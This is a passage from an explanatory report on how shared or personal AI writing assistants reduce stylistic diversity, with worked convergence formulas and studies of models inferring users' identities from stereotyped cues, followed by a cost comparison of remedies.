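Here α is how fast a writer adapts, and λ is how strongly the assistant pulls compared with the writer's own preference. The assistant may be the same for everyone and never change, or the same for everyone but retrained on what they all write. A personal assistant learns from a mixture in which the writer's own text has a share of ρ and everybody's text has the rest. If λ is the same for all writers, the gap between any two of them ends up as

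with a shared assistant: (1 − λ) × gap between their preferred styles

with personal assistants: (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ) × gap between their preferred styles

Suppose Asha would naturally begin 90% of her requests with "kindly" and Ravi 30% of his. The assistant's default is 10%, and λ is 0.8.

| Assistant | Asha | Ravi | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 30% | 60 |
| Shared, never retrained | 26% | 14% | 12 |
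| Shared, retrained on both writers | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| Personal, half from own text (ρ = 0.5) | 70% | 50% | 20 |
| Personal, all from own text (ρ = 1) | 90% | 30% | 60 |

Retraining a shared assistant on its users removes its foreign default but leaves the two writers just as alike. Partial personalisation helps little. Even if 90% of the feedback came from each writer's own text, the gap between them would be 43 points instead of 60.

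The recovery also takes time, because every personal assistant starts from the same default. If α is 0.5 and each update replaces three quarters of the assistant's old style, the gap still shrinks from 60 points to 36 after one round and 35 after two, even with full personalisation. It recovers to 48 after ten rounds.

The researchers' own simulations, with 100 writers and ten features of style, follow the same pattern. Their measure of diversity started at about 0.175. It ended at 0.057 when personal assistants learned only from the whole population, and at 0.171 when each assistant learned only from its own user.

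Thejaswi and colleagues did not fit the model to any real writing, so these numbers illustrate its assumptions and don't predict what writers will do. The most important assumption is that a writer's preferred style never changes. Someone who reads an assistant's prose every day may come to like it, and then their original preference would no longer pull them back to their old style.

They also explain why users might choose too much conformity. Let *b* be the value of being easy to read, *c* the cost of not sounding like oneself and θ the value a writer places on standing out. In their simplest case, the pull each writer accepts is

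λ = (*b* − θ)/(*b* − θ + *c*), or 0 if *b* is less than θ

With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and θ = 1, this is 0.67. But each writer ignores the benefit that their distinctiveness brings to others by making their surroundings more varied. Counting that benefit would lower the best λ to 0.5 and make the population's diversity 2.25 times as high. A settings menu may therefore preserve less variety than its users would collectively want, even if each chooses sensibly. There is no such loss if nobody values distinctiveness, because θ is then 0.

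### When the assistant guesses who the user is

An assistant that lacks samples of a user's writing may fall back on clues about the user's identity. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), a study of how ChatGPT responds to users' inferred politics, describes this as reducing people to "feature vectors". It cites research in which models linked names to particular cultures, with especially strong biases for Korea, India and Russia.

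*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested such guessing in 14,000 simulated conversations with three small open models. The simulated users asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or teasing by friends. Some conversations mentioned neutral items such as bread, and others items that research associates with a group, such as miso soup for Asian people. The study then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to see which group the model seemed to have assigned to the user.

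After conversations full of stereotypically Asian items, the probe classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time in Gemma 2, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. In Llama 3.1, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. Asking "What is my race?" would rarely have revealed this, because the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of their answers to such questions. But when a user asked for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

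Even when users stated their identity, the probe did not always find it. In Gemma, for several kinds of user, including people who had introduced themselves as white, the probe found the stereotyped group in 56 to 74% of conversations and the stated one in only 24 to 39%. The visible effects were smaller. Only Gemma consistently mentioned the wrong group more often in its advice and stories, and only for gender. The conversations also contained more stereotypes than most real ones would.

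Steering the models towards a user's stated identity worked well. Steering them towards having no information about the user mostly failed, and the models' advice and stories mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. Neplenbroek and colleagues argue that users should know when a model infers their identity and should control whether it uses the inference.

A correct guess can also do harm if the assistant adapts to the group instead of the person. In the earlier example of formality scores, the variance was 5 within the two groups and 1 between them. If each group has its own assistant and λ is again 0.8, then under Thejaswi and colleagues' formula for a retrained shared assistant, everyone moves four fifths of the way to their group's average. The variance within the groups falls to 5 × 0.2² = 0.2, while the variance between them stays at 1. Group membership then explains 83% of the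 variation, up from 17%. An assistant personalised by ethnicity would thus make people's writing more typical of their group, even if it had an accurate picture of each group's average.

### Costs and access compared with rules

| Remedy | Who can apply it | What it requires | What it must know about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Developer or user | A sentence or two | Nothing |
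| Guardian model with local policies | Developer | Policies and a second model that checks text | Usually the country |
| Fine-tuning on a group's answers | Anyone who can train the model | Thousands of real answers and some computing | The group, if the model is to answer as a member |
| Steering | Anyone with access to the model's internal activity | Thousands of paired texts in two varieties | The dialect, or nothing if steering is always on |
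| Personal assistant | Developer, or a user who supplies samples | The user's own writing | How that person writes |

Text from real speakers is harder to obtain than computing power, and steering also needs that text paired with a reliable translation. Zhang and colleagues needed only two data-centre processors for fine-tuning, and steering needs no training. Large collections of tweets exist for AAE but not for many other varieties, so speakers of those varieties might have to rely on written instructions for longer.

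Access is also unequal. A user of a closed commercial chatbot can write an instruction but can't reach the model's internal activity, so only the company could steer it. The company would then be choosing a dialect for people who may not want one from a machine. Choosing a dialect is easier to justify in an editing tool, which can match the text it is given. An instruction to keep the writer's wording also relies on that text, and it doesn't require knowing who the writer is.

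A personal assistant that learns from a person's past emails also doesn't need ethnic labels. However, it needs access to private emails that the person wrote without a model's help. Someone who has used a chatbot for two years may have few recent emails like that, and an assistant trained on the rest would learn the model's default style as if it were the user's.
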